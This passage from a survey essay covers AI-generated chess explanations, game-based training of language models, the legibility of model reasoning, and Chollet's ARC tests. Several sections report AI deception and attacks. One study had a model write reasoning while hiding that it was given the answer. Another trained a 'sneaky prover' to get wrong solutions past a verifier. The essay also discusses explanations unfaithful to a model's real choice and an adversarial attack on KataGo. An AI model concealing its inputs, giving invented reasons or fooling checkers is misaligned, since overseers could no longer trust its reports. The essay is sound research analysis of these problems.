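Press and Golubev, who work at Nebius, designed a test for claims that are true but explain nothing. They treat a reason as a motif, a small computer function that returns "true" or "false" for any chess position. Two examples are "The player to move is ahead in material" and "Black has a pawn on d6".

Each test starts from a position in a master game, with a best move that gives a modest advantage and a weaker move that does not. Stockfish then plays on in several ways to produce three groups of positions:

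- Positives come after the best move and keep its advantage.
- Negatives come after the weaker move.
- Nearby negatives also begin with the best move, but a later mistake has thrown the advantage away.

Press and Golubev show a language model four positive and four negative positions, but never a nearby negative, and the model proposes motifs that are true of the positives and false of the negatives. Press and Golubev then test each motif on eight new positions from each group. A motif's score is its lowest accuracy on any group.

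In one of their examples, the best move is a pawn capture on d4 and the weaker one is a queen capture on b5. "Black has a pawn on d6" is true after the first and false after the second, so a player could use it to tell which move was played. It explains very little about why one side is better, because the pawn is still on d6 in the nearby negative, where the advantage has gone. If this motif were right about all eight positives and all eight negatives but wrong about seven of the eight nearby negatives, its accuracies would be 100%, 100% and 12.5%. These average 71%, but its score would be 12.5%.

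Language models that received only the example positions mostly proposed motifs of this kind. To fix this, Press and Golubev's BinProp first has the model build a stock of general motifs. In each of 100 steps, the model proposes a motif and the program tests it on 100,000 winning positions and 100,000 losing ones. The motif of being ahead in material fits 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones, a difference of 56 percentage points. The program keeps a motif if the difference is more than one point and the motif doesn't largely duplicate another. To explain a move, the program picks motifs from the stock that fit the example positions.

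| Model | Score without BinProp | Score with BinProp |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.1% | 29.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.9% | 29.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.2% | 20.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.3% | 21.4% |
| Average of all eight models tested | 7.9% | 23.5% |

The improvement is large, but the scores are low. A function that gave a random answer for each position would average about 35%, because it would be right about half the time in every group. Real motifs tend to be true of nearly all or nearly none of the positions in a group, and a motif that fails on one whole group scores zero. So the scores are useful for comparing methods, but a score of 29.6% does not show that a motif is better than guessing.

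Fifteen titled players compared explanations with and without BinProp, not knowing which was which. They preferred BinProp's in 59.9% of 232 choices, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 48.5% to 70.9%, so the result is compatible with no preference. Pairs of players chose the same explanation only 63% of the time. On questions where everyone agreed, BinProp's share rose to 74.6%, with a wider interval of 48.4% to 94.7%.

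Press and Golubev also ran their test on an adapted version of Cui and colleagues' method, which scored 2.4%. This score is weak evidence of the method's value to a player, because the method produces a plan for answering the opponent's moves in one position, while the test rewards general features that separate good positions from bad ones.

### Plausible reasons and faithful ones

An explanation is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, and faithful if it reports what led the program to its choice. Suppose a program moves a knight and writes that the knight now defends a pawn. This may be true, and a good reason for the move, even if something else led the program to choose it. To test whether the explanation is faithful, a researcher could change the position so that nothing threatens the pawn and see whether the program still chooses the move.

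BinProp finds features that are associated with the engine's evaluations, without using the engine's internal workings, and a language model then writes the final text. Press and Golubev state that their score does not measure whether a motif reproduces the engine's internal reasoning.

In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used deliberately invented explanations. They gave a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, chess puzzles with Stockfish's solutions, and told it to reason as if it did not know the answer and not to mention that it had been given one. They trained a small model, C1, on about 39,000 of these texts, then trained it further with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the correct first move.

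This training raised C1's accuracy from near zero to 48.1% on 900 puzzles, ahead of the 40.8% that Gemini 3 Flash scored without help. GPT-5 scored 76.7% but generated almost 70 times as much text. In a smaller experiment, accuracy fell from 20.1% to 16.3% when the texts were no longer written as if the writer were discovering the answer. C1's ability was narrow, however. It lost all 32 full games that Bhaskar and colleagues had it play.

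Tang and colleagues describe C1's explanations as faithful and grounded. They are grounded in the sense that the training texts lead to a move that Stockfish has verified. But Stockfish found the move by searching, not by the reasoning the text describes. Tang and colleagues suspect that the texts do not capture the real logic of harder puzzles, and suggest that this is why reinforcement learning did not help there. Accuracy on the hardest group fell from 26% to 22%, though with only 100 puzzles that could be chance.

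QUEEN's training texts are more plausibly faithful, because each one reports the comparison of three moves that decided its recommendation. When QUEEN explains a new position, though, it generates a similar text in one pass without carrying out the comparison. Writing out the lines may help it choose a move, since a language model's later words depend on its earlier ones, or the activations from Leela may already have determined the choice before it writes anything.

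Bhaskar and colleagues tested one version of this worry, that QUEEN copies Leela's move and adds a justification. In 1,000 positions with at least five good moves, QUEEN chose a different move from Leela in 53.8%. They conclude that it does not simply reproduce Leela's choice. That is a reasonable conclusion about the moves, although an imperfect copy would also disagree most often where several moves are about equally good. The test does not examine whether QUEEN's stated reasons affect its move. Researchers could check this by altering a reason halfway through the text and seeing whether the recommended move changes.

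It is also unclear what a faithful explanation of an engine's move would contain. Stockfish compares numbers, so an exact report of its search would be the kind of print-out that Michie thought would overwhelm people. Schaeffer and Plaat's account of Deep Blue's bishop move faithfully reported how the scores changed, but they supplied the chess reason themselves. To explain a neural network's move faithfully, researchers would have to connect the words of the explanation to patterns in the network's activations, as the studies of AlphaZero began to do.

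A chess student may not need a faithful explanation. The student wants to know why a move is good, and a true reason that applies in other games is useful even if the engine never computed it. Someone deciding when to trust a system does need a faithful explanation, because an invented reason doesn't help them predict when the system will fail. This difference is easy to miss in chess, because a player can check a doubtful recommendation with a strong engine.

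### Whether players learn from the explanations

Michie's ultra-strong grade requires that people play better after reading an explanation, but most of this work does not measure that. The titled players in Press and Golubev's study and the raters in Harini S I and colleagues' study said which text they preferred, while the people in Hebbar and colleagues' study checked statements. C1's progress shows that invented reasoning can train a network, and Tang and colleagues present better chess teaching for people as a future goal.

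Cui and colleagues come closest to testing usefulness, because they judge a description by how well somebody plays with its help. An engine first produces a small tree of moves for a puzzle, with its best move at each of the player's turns and up to three strong replies at each of the opponent's. A language model then describes this tree. The player solves the puzzle using the description, and Stockfish evaluates the final position.

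At each turn, the test tries up to three opponent replies and continues with the one that the player handles worst. A description that covers only the expected line can therefore fail, as it would in a real game when the opponent deviates from it.

Cui and colleagues report that the descriptions helped both people and language models. On 100 puzzles, lists of concepts such as "fork" or "king safety" usually helped the language models little, because a concept does not tell a player which move to make. The models did better with the tree itself, given as structured data, than with the descriptions, so the descriptions had left out some useful detail.

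These results cover only help given during a puzzle, and a player who solves it by following a good plan may remember nothing the next day. Cui and colleagues also warn against relying on language models in place of human players. A language model can read a tree of moves as data, but most people would find a paragraph of advice much easier to use.

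## Language models rewarded only for winning or for right answers

Unlike a chess engine, a language model can explain things before it is trained for a narrow score, so researchers can test it before and after that training and measure any loss. QUEEN learned chess partly from written explanations. In the studies below, the reward depends on a result, such as a win, a good move or a correct answer. Some add a small bonus for layout or language, but none rewards the quality of the model's written reasoning.

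### Self-play on three small games

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (a miniature form of poker) and a simple negotiation game. One model plays both sides, writing some reasoning and then a move on each turn. At the end of the game, the winning side receives +1 and the losing side −1, or both receive 0 for a draw. The self-play contains no maths problems and no examples of good reasoning.

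The two sides often have unequal chances of winning, so the raw result is a poor guide to how well each side played. Liu and colleagues keep a running average b of the results for each side in each game. Training strengthens or weakens the model's behaviour according to R − b, where R is the new result. Suppose the first player in noughts and crosses has averaged +0.4 and the second −0.4. A draw scores 0 for both, so it counts as −0.4 for the first player and +0.4 for the second.

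A model trained this way improved at the three games and at three others it had never seen, including Snake and a dice game. Its average win rate against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 18.7% before training to 59.5% after. Liu and colleagues also gave five models eight tests, six in maths and two in science and general knowledge. The table shows the average scores and, for comparison, those of versions that learned by imitating 25,000 winning games from a larger model.

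| Model | Before | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

From the first column to the last, scores rose in 39 of the 40 comparisons (five models on eight tests each) and stayed the same in one. This is strong evidence against the idea that a model rewarded only for winning must get worse at everything else.

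The three base models, which had only learned to continue text, gained between 8 and 10.5 points. The other two had already learned to follow instructions or to reason at length, and they gained 2.0 and 1.4. A base model may have the knowledge to solve a problem and still fail because it doesn't work through it in order. Before training, the base model won 17.5% of its games of noughts and crosses, while a program that chose moves at random won 24.5%. Some of what it learned was probably basic habits such as working through a problem in order. An ordinary instruction-trained model averaged 57.6% across the six games without this self-play, almost as much as the game-trained model.

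Liu and colleagues think the model learned something more specific from the games. In one poker example, the model has a hand that cannot win, so it compares folding, which loses one chip, with calling, which loses two. They used GPT-4.1 to search 290 games and 46,792 maths solutions for this kind of case-by-case analysis. Late in training, it appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. Calculations of expected value appeared in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions. The same habits therefore occur in both games and maths, but other training might have produced them too.

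The training is also fragile. When Liu and colleagues left out the running averages, the reasoning the model wrote before each move shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, leaving only moves such as "bet", and its maths score fell from 35% to 12%. Rewarding wins was not enough to keep the model reasoning. But the version that kept reasoning also learned the games faster, so the collapse seems to come from a fault in the training method, not from reasoning getting in the way of winning.

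### How much of the gain comes from the games

Other papers, including *Stratagem* (2026), build on this method. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the most useful comparison in *GameSmith*, which tests whether games teach more than the same amount of other material. They had a larger model, Qwen3-32B, play games against itself, and trained the smaller Qwen3-4B-Base to imitate its reasoning and moves. They trained another copy of the small model to imitate Qwen3-32B's answers to reasoning problems unrelated to games.

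| Training of Qwen3-4B-Base | Average on 13 tests |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5 |
| Imitation, three games from *SPIRAL* | 60.6 |
| Imitation, reasoning problems without games | 60.8 |
| Imitation, 29 families of games | 62.5 |
| The same 29 families, then self-play | 64.9 |

Training on the three small games helped about as much as training on ordinary reasoning problems, and training on a wider range of games helped slightly more. This is encouraging for the use of games in training, since a program can generate as many as it needs and determine the winner itself. It is weaker evidence about the effect of rewarding wins, because imitating the larger model accounts for 17 of the 19.4 points gained and self-play for the other 2.4.

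Li and colleagues used language models to write the additional games. One model wrote a description of the rules, a second turned it into a program, and a third wrote its own program from the same description. If the two programs ever disagreed about who had won, the researchers rejected the game. This check matters when the result is the only reward, because a faulty game would reward the wrong play.

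In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning without a teacher to train Qwen3.5-4B on 100 game tasks, which it saw as grids of text characters. The trained model solved 63.48% of new problems from Reasoning Gym, a collection of reasoning tasks. It did better than the original model and versions trained on maths or computer code. Creus Castanyer and colleagues limit their claim to this collection. Game training would have an advantage on its problems if they resemble puzzles and games more than school exams.

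*Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that trains a model on moves ranked by a search. The method raised the average score on six maths tests from 24.1 to 36.6. However, Qwen3-8B was already close to its ceiling in maths when it could reason at length before answering.

Together, these results suggest that training on games can improve other kinds of reasoning, mostly in small models that had little training in reasoning. They don't show how much games would add to the strongest current models, which have already had a great deal of such training. The studies also measured right answers, and a model that solves more maths problems may not have become better at explaining the solutions to a person.

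### Snake, and the cost of imitation

In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts images as well as text, on two visual games. In Snake, two snakes compete for apples on a 10-by-10 board, and the model must name the best and worst next moves. In Rotation, it sees two views of an object and must decide whether the object has turned by 90 or 180 degrees. A correct answer earns 1 point, and correct formatting earns another 0.1.

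The trained model won between 6 and 9 of its 10 Snake matches against each of seven other models, including the version it started from, though 10 matches per opponent is a small sample. In Rotation, its accuracy rose from 47.4%, about what guessing would give, to 71.9%. Its total score on seven Atari games it had not trained on also rose, from 1,253 to 2,251. Most of that gain came from *Ms. Pacman*, and its score in *Breakout* fell from 9 to 0.

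Outside games, its average rose from 47.7% to 50.6% on maths problems with diagrams and from 44.8% to 57.1% on geometry. Its score on a broad set of visual tests, such as reading documents and recognising relations between objects, barely changed (72.4 before and 72.2 after). Several models that other groups had trained on maths and reasoning problems did worse on these visual tests than the original model.

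Xie and colleagues then varied the training on Snake alone. In two comparisons, they changed what the model was told and what it was rewarded for. In another, they trained it to imitate the correct answers from the same game data instead of using reinforcement learning.

| Training on Snake | Maths | Geometry | Arithmetic in 3D scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 44.8 | 54.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, with hints | 49.4 | 55.0 | 82.6 |
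| Reinforcement learning, without hints | 48.0 | 50.1 | 80.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, random moves rewarded | 47.5 | 47.5 | 55.4 |
| Imitation | 38.0 | 32.1 | 71.5 |

The hints were instructions in the prompt, such as how to find the nearest apple by adding the horizontal and vertical distances. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, wrote them in mathematical terms. Without the hints, the gain in maths almost disappeared, so the game alone did not teach the model much maths. Most of the gain in the 3D scenes and about half of the gain in geometry remained. Rewarding random moves produced little improvement, so the model had to learn something about the game for its other scores to rise much.

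The last row shows the clearest loss in these game studies. A model trained to imitate correct Snake moves lost almost 10 points in maths and almost 13 in geometry. The successful runs used the same game, so the narrowness of the task alone does not explain the losses.

### Why training erases abilities

Researchers call this kind of loss catastrophic forgetting. A neural network uses many of the same parameters for different tasks, so changing them to improve at a new task can make it worse at an old one. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared how much forgetting reinforcement learning and imitation cause.

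They trained a small language model, Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, on maths, science questions and the use of software tools, each time with both methods. The reward depended only on whether the model succeeded. Before and after training, they tested it on unrelated tasks, including general knowledge, common sense, following instructions and programming. They trained dozens of versions with different settings to compare models that had learned the new task equally well.

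As the model improved at the new task, its scores on the old tasks stayed nearly the same if it was trained with reinforcement learning but fell if it was trained by imitation. The fall was sharpest when the new task was maths, where even a small improvement came with a large loss on the old tasks.

Their explanation concerns how far training moves a model from its original behaviour. Let π₀(y) be the original model's probability of giving answer y to a question from the new task, and π(y) the trained model's probability. The distance for that question is

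KL(π₀‖π) = Σ π₀(y) · ln(π₀(y)/π(y)),

summed over all possible answers and then averaged over questions. This is the kind of measure that kept the Diplomacy agent Diplodocus close to human play, although here it serves only to describe what training did.

In an invented example, a question has two acceptable answers, A and B, and one wrong answer, C. Two methods of training both raise the share of acceptable answers from 80% to 98%:

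| Answer | Original model | After reinforcement learning | After imitating examples of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (acceptable) | 60% | 73.5% | 2% |
| B (acceptable) | 20% | 24.5% | 96% |
| C (wrong) | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| Distance from the original | 0 | 0.30 | 2.19 |

Reinforcement learning makes the model's own successful answers more likely. If answers A and B both succeed, a model that prefers A can keep preferring it. Imitation trains the model to match a set of examples. If those examples all contain B, the model has to stop preferring A even though A works, and this larger change is more likely to disturb its other abilities.

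Shenfeld and colleagues tested this idea on a small network that recognised handwritten digits and items of clothing. They trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones and counted any even digit as a correct answer for an even image. The distance on the digit task accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. In the language models, it accounted for 71%.

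They also worked out which digit labels would teach the task perfectly while changing the network as little as possible. A network that imitated those labels forgot less than one trained by reinforcement learning. When a network imitated data from a reinforcement-trained model, it forgot about as much as that model had. Whether imitation does harm therefore depends on what the model imitates. This may be why imitation did damage when the examples came from a Snake program but helped in the studies by Liu, Li and their colleagues, where small models mostly learned from the written reasoning of a larger related model.

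On this account, training for a narrow score does the most damage when it forces a model far from its earlier behaviour, which a narrow reward does not always do. But the evidence comes from small models and fairly short training, and longer training could move a model further. The tests also didn't measure how well the models explain things. A model could keep its general knowledge and programming ability and still write reasoning that people find harder to follow.

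### A reward for the right chess move

Chess is a harder test than Snake or noughts and crosses. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, trained three small language models on 19,200 positions from Lichess puzzles. Each model received the position and a list of legal moves, and had to write its reasoning before choosing a move.

The researchers compared two rewards. The first gave 1 point for the solution's move and nothing for any other. The second used a separate chess network, rated 2299, to estimate the chance of winning after each move, and gave that chance as the reward. A move with an estimated 67% chance received 0.67. Both rewards included small bonuses for correct layout and for writing in English.

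The graded reward usually worked better, but no model solved more than about 30% of new puzzles, while chess players or programs rated 1800 solve about 66.5%. Hwang and colleagues also tried training two of the models first on 1,000 examples of chess reasoning from OpenAI's o3, a stronger model. The two models then wrote longer and more orderly texts, but their final results were no better, and one model got worse.

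A simple test suggests why. Given a position and up to five moves, none of the original models ever correctly said where the pieces would stand afterwards. In another test, instruction-trained models chose the better of two moves 52% to 54% of the time, little better than chance. Hwang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly strengthens knowledge a model already has, and that these models knew too little chess. Newer language models play much better, so the result does not set a limit for language models in general.

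Their samples also show that explanations can become meaningless when they earn no reward. After training with the all-or-nothing reward, Llama 3.1 8B produced several hundred unrelated English words, including the names of companies and American cities, and no usable move. The small bonus for writing in English did not prevent this. This version also did poorly on the puzzles, so its loss of clear language did not bring better chess.

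In another sample, a model trained with the graded reward found checkmate in one move, but its explanation put the black king in the centre of the board when it was in the corner. The reward scored the move, not the description, so it did nothing to correct the error. These are single examples and don't show how common such errors were.

Hwang and colleagues measured only chess, so their experiment does not show whether other abilities rose or fell. They mention an earlier project, ChessLLM, which reached a rating of 1788 after training on 20 billion word fragments from complete games. They warn that such training can make a model produce bits of chess notation instead of ordinary language. They did not measure this effect, but it is the loss that the original claim predicts.

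*The Weight of Silence* (2026) reports a more favourable result for a chess model that reasons in internal activity instead of words. Reinforcement learning reached a similar ceiling in move quality, but the trained model made fewer illegal moves and stopped announcing checkmates that did not exist. Software can check whether a move is legal or a position is checkmate, but it is much harder to check automatically whether a sentence about a bishop's long-term prospects is true or useful.

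### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the language of its reasoning

The best-known example of training for right answers comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models, DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1. The company trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning without showing it any examples of reasoning. One rule checked whether the model's final answer was correct, and another checked whether it had put its working and its answer in the right places.

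The training method compares several attempts at the same question. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a maths problem and two are right. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25. Each right attempt is 0.75 above average, and each wrong one is 0.25 below it. The method scales these differences and uses them to make the text of the right attempts more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely.

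The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American maths competition for school pupils, rose from about 16% to more than 70%. It learned to reason at length without imitating any human solution. This supports the view that rewarding results can produce abilities nobody specified.

The written reasoning was hard to read, however, and mixed languages. *DeepSeek-R1* links the mixing to the base model's training data, which was in several languages, especially English and Chinese. The reward did not penalize it. If one of the two right attempts in the example switches from English to Chinese halfway through, training makes the whole text more likely, including the switch, because the calculation does not distinguish the steps that led to the answer from habits that happened to accompany them.

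DeepSeek added several stages of training to produce the more readable model, DeepSeek-R1:

1. The base model imitated thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), some of these came from R1-Zero, after filtering and correction by people.
2. Reinforcement learning continued with an additional reward for keeping to one language.
3. The model imitated selected examples of both reasoning and other tasks, such as writing.
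4. A final round of reinforcement learning rewarded helpful and harmless answers as well as good reasoning.

*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) notes that performance fell when DeepSeek rewarded the model for using consistent language, and describes this as a trade of test scores for readability. DeepSeek called the loss slight. The finished R1 still scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, so DeepSeek made the model more readable without making it weak. The other stages of training may have more than made up for the loss.

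Stockfish's developers deleted their readable evaluation once it added almost no strength. DeepSeek kept its language reward even though it lowered the model's performance, because the company wanted people to use the model. Unlike the developers of a chess engine, a company that sells a general assistant has a reason to give up some performance for readable language.

Keeping to one language is only a small part of being readable. A text entirely in English can still skip steps, use undefined terms or, as in Hwang and colleagues' sample, consist of words in no sensible order. A reward for keeping to one language would not penalize any of these faults.

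### Training for solutions that people can check

About six months before R1, researchers at OpenAI tried rewarding something closer to readability. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls reasoning legible if it is clear and easy to check. The researchers used school maths problems with known answers and found that training a model only for correct answers could make its solutions less legible. OpenAI reported that people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when judging solutions from a heavily optimised model as when judging those from a less optimised one.

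Their remedy uses a small model, the verifier, as a stand-in for a reader with limited ability. Training goes through repeated rounds:

1. The verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. A "helpful" prover learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. A "sneaky" prover learns to write incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts.
4. The verifier trains again on the new solutions, which makes it harder to mislead.

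The sneaky prover keeps the verifier from relying on superficial signs. If the verifier accepted every solution with numbered steps, the helpful prover could get its solutions accepted just by numbering the steps, which would help no one. Once the sneaky prover numbers its steps too, the verifier has to check the mathematics.

As training continued, people with limited time became better at judging whether the helpful prover's solutions were correct, although no people had taken part in the training rounds. This result measures whether people reach the right verdict, so it is stronger than a preference for one text over another. But people also became worse at catching the sneaky prover's wrong solutions, so developers would have to be sure which of the two models they were releasing.

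The helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only for correct answers, a loss of accuracy that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Similarly, Hamade and colleagues' chess programs gave up strength in ordinary games to leave positions that a weak partner could handle. In both cases, the training objective included a stand-in for somebody less able than the program, and the program adapted to that stand-in.

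The small verifier worked as a substitute for people in this experiment because both could follow school mathematics. On much harder problems, a verifier might accept solutions with steps that it has learned to recognise but that most people would not understand. Language models have moved far beyond school mathematics since 2024, so the study is better evidence that the method can work than of the trade-offs it would involve today.

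### Unreadable working and poor explanations

Models of this kind usually write out their working before settling on an answer, then give the answer with any explanation. R1-Zero was trained to put the working and the answer in separate parts of its output. Faults in one are only weak evidence of faults in the other.

A mathematician can publish a clear proof based on rough notes that no one else can read. Similarly, a language model could work in two languages and then present a tidy solution in one. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1* discusses whether a model should work in any language, or even in computer code, and translate the result for the user. If the translation is accurate, the user gets a readable explanation and the developer doesn't have to make the working readable.

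Written working can also be readable but partly false. In the sample that found checkmate in one, a chess player could see that the working described the wrong king position. Without the running averages, Liu and colleagues' model ended up writing only a move. The chess model in *The Weight of Silence* had no written working to read, yet its statements about checkmate became more reliable.

Researchers have measured different parts of this problem. Liu and colleagues counted characters, which was enough to detect that working had disappeared. Xie and colleagues treated longer texts as a sign of better reasoning, but longer texts can be harder for people to use, as may have happened in the study of circuit faults. A test of language consistency detects mixed languages but misses nonsense written in a single language. Kirchner and colleagues tested whether people could tell right solutions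 from wrong ones, which comes closest to measuring what a reader gets from a text. Their test does not show whether the reader could solve the next problem alone, which Michie's ultra-strong grade would require.

As with explanations of chess moves, a student can do without the model's working, but a supervisor may need it, because a polished explanation can leave out a guess, a mistake that happened to cancel out, or a doubtful assumption. Translating the working at the end would help the supervisor only if somebody could check the translation against the original for important omissions.

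## Game skill and general intelligence in Chollet's argument and the ARC tests

Training on games sometimes improves a language model's scores on other problems, but this doesn't prove general ability, because the model may have already practiced something similar. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argued that skill at any one task is weak evidence of a system's intelligence, because developers can produce that skill by building knowledge of the task into the system or giving it unlimited training data.

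Thompson's endgame table is an extreme case of built-in knowledge, since a program that looks up every move has nothing to learn. AlphaZero started with little more than the rules of chess, but it played 44 million training games against itself. A person who played ten games a day for 40 years would play 146,000, about one three-hundredth of AlphaZero's total.

Chess once seemed a good test of intelligence because people need general abilities, such as planning and memory, to learn to play it well. Chollet argued that the same skill does not show intelligence in a program, which can reach it without those abilities. He concluded that skill at a task shows intelligence only if the task is itself to learn new skills across a broad range.

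Chollet also remarked that optimising one measure tends to produce shortcuts in everything left unmeasured. His example was Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, where winning programs are often so specialised for the contest that they don't work on the real problem behind it.

### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills over a range of tasks. The formula takes three quantities into account for each task:

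- Priors, P, are the share of the solution that the system contains before it starts learning.
- Experience, E, is the amount of new, relevant information that the system receives while it learns.
- Generalisation difficulty, GD, is the share of the solution that the training leaves open. It is 0 if the simplest solution to the training examples also solves the test, and close to 1 if that solution is almost no help.

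A system that reaches the required skill at a task scores roughly GD/(P + E), where GD is the task's generalization difficulty, P is the system's prior knowledge and E is its experience. Chollet averages these scores across tasks, giving more weight to more valuable ones.

In an invented example, two learners get the same score on the same test. Learner B had five times as much relevant experience, and its training resembled the test more closely:

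| | Learner A | Learner B |
|---|---|---|
| Test score | 90% | 90% |
| Priors (P) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Experience (E) | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Generalisation difficulty (GD) | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| GD/(P + E) | 1.5 | 0.25 |

A ranking by score would put them level, but by Chollet's measure A is six times as intelligent.

Nobody can calculate these numbers for a real system, because the exact definitions depend on the length of the shortest program that solves a task, and no general method can find that length. The result also depends on which tasks the range includes. In practice, researchers have to design tests on which neither prior knowledge nor practice helps much.

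The definition leaves out some things that users care about. A and B are equally useful to a chess player who wants to check a sacrifice. The difference between them matters when the task changes and someone has to wait or pay for the system to learn again.

### General game playing

Researchers had tried to reward breadth long before Chollet's paper. In the early 1990s Barney Pell, then a doctoral student at Cambridge, objected that a chess machine's programmers do most of the interesting analysis themselves. He proposed a contest called Metagame, in which a generator produces new chess-like games and the competing programs receive the rules shortly before they play.

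Pell's program, Metagamer, used the rules of each game to work out an evaluation function, including values for the pieces. These values were broadly similar to those experts use in known games such as chess, and Metagamer arrived at them without playing any games. AlphaZero later needed millions of games to learn similar values.

Michael Genesereth, Nathaniel Love and Pell described a larger contest in *General Game Playing* (2005). The organisers use a logical language to specify each game's starting position, its legal moves and their effects, when it ends and how players score. Programs get time to study the description, then a fixed time for each move. Since developers don't know the games in advance, they can't prepare an opening book or tune the value of a knight.

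The winner of the first contest, in 2005, derived an evaluation function from the rules, as Metagamer had. Programs using Monte Carlo tree search soon overtook this approach. They play a game to the end many times, using largely random moves, and favour the moves that most often lead to a win. CadiaPlayer, from Reykjavik University, used this method to win in 2007, 2008 and 2012. The program could play a new game respectably without forming any general idea about it.

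The contest therefore produced programs with the breadth it rewarded, but only across games whose rules a program can simulate. It did not reward programs for explaining a game to a person, and the most successful method moved away from the kind of analysis that might have helped them do so. Because the programs were given a complete description of the rules, they also did not have to work out how an unfamiliar situation works, as people must in most new tasks.

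### A hole in superhuman Go

Great skill can also have gaps. In Go, a connected group of stones is captured when the opponent fills every empty point next to it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat one fixed copy of KataGo, the program Shin and colleagues used to rate professional moves.

The attacker lets KataGo form a ring of stones around a small group, then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo rates the ring as safe until it is too late, although a reasonably good human player would see the danger. The attacker won more than 97% of its games when KataGo used enough search to be superhuman, and 72% even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Human amateurs beat the attacker easily, so it had found a specific weakness without becoming good at Go.

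People could use the strategy too. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers, studied the attacker's games and then won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help, the *Financial Times* reported in 2023. He thought an intermediate player could learn the method, but his own results don't show that, because he was a strong player, one level below the top amateur rank.

KataGo had learned from games against itself, in which neither side had much reason to build such rings. Similarly, the cooking programs never learned what happens when a partner fails to step aside. But Wang and colleagues' attacker could play millions of games against a copy of KataGo that never adapted, an advantage that no human opponent gets. Nobody has searched for weaknesses in a human champion this way, so the result shows that KataGo's skill is uneven but not that human skill is free of similar holes.

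Tom Tseng, Euan McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, and trained a new attacker against each:

| Defence | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| KataGo's developers add ring positions to its training | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of attack and retraining | 81% |
| A different type of neural network | 78% |

Some defences stopped the original attack, so they help against a person who has memorised it. But most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring. Even with unlimited practice, KataGo had learned to handle particular examples without learning the general point that a ring of stones can be captured.

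### From grid puzzles to games without instructions

Chollet's paper also introduced a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), later renamed ARC-AGI-1. According to Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), each puzzle shows two to six pairs of small coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as "move the objects as if gravity pulled them", and apply it to a new grid. The rule changes from one puzzle to the next. Chollet wanted the puzzles to depend only on knowledge that nearly everyone has about things like objects, counting and simple geometry.

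In the first public contest, in 2020, the best of 913 teams solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by trying huge numbers of possible programs. People need about 30 seconds for a typical puzzle.

Built-in knowledge also helped on this test. Cognizant designed a small network around the layout of the grids and trained it only on ARC data. It solved about 76% of a public set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles after roughly four hours of training and testing on a single processor, and the same approach solved about 17% of the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The company ran these tests itself, but they illustrate Chollet's argument well by showing that a network made for one kind of puzzle can match much larger general models on it.

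AI systems took longer to do well on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists a winning contest score of 24.03%, from a team that relied heavily on artificial training puzzles. At the end of 2025, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, put the best commercial model at 37.6%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4% by July 2026.

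The foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based video games, in March 2026. The player receives no rules and no goal. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a player has to explore, build a model of how the game works, set a goal and plan how to reach it. Of these, Genesereth's contest left only the planning to the player, because the description of the rules explained how the game worked and gave the goal.

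The score rewards efficient learning as well as success. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for each level:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1.

The human figure is the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten first-time players. If that person needed 10 actions, a program that needs 20 scores 25% for the level, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more. A program can therefore finish many levels and still get a low score, and its percentage can't be compared with one from ARC-AGI-1 or ARC-AGI-2.

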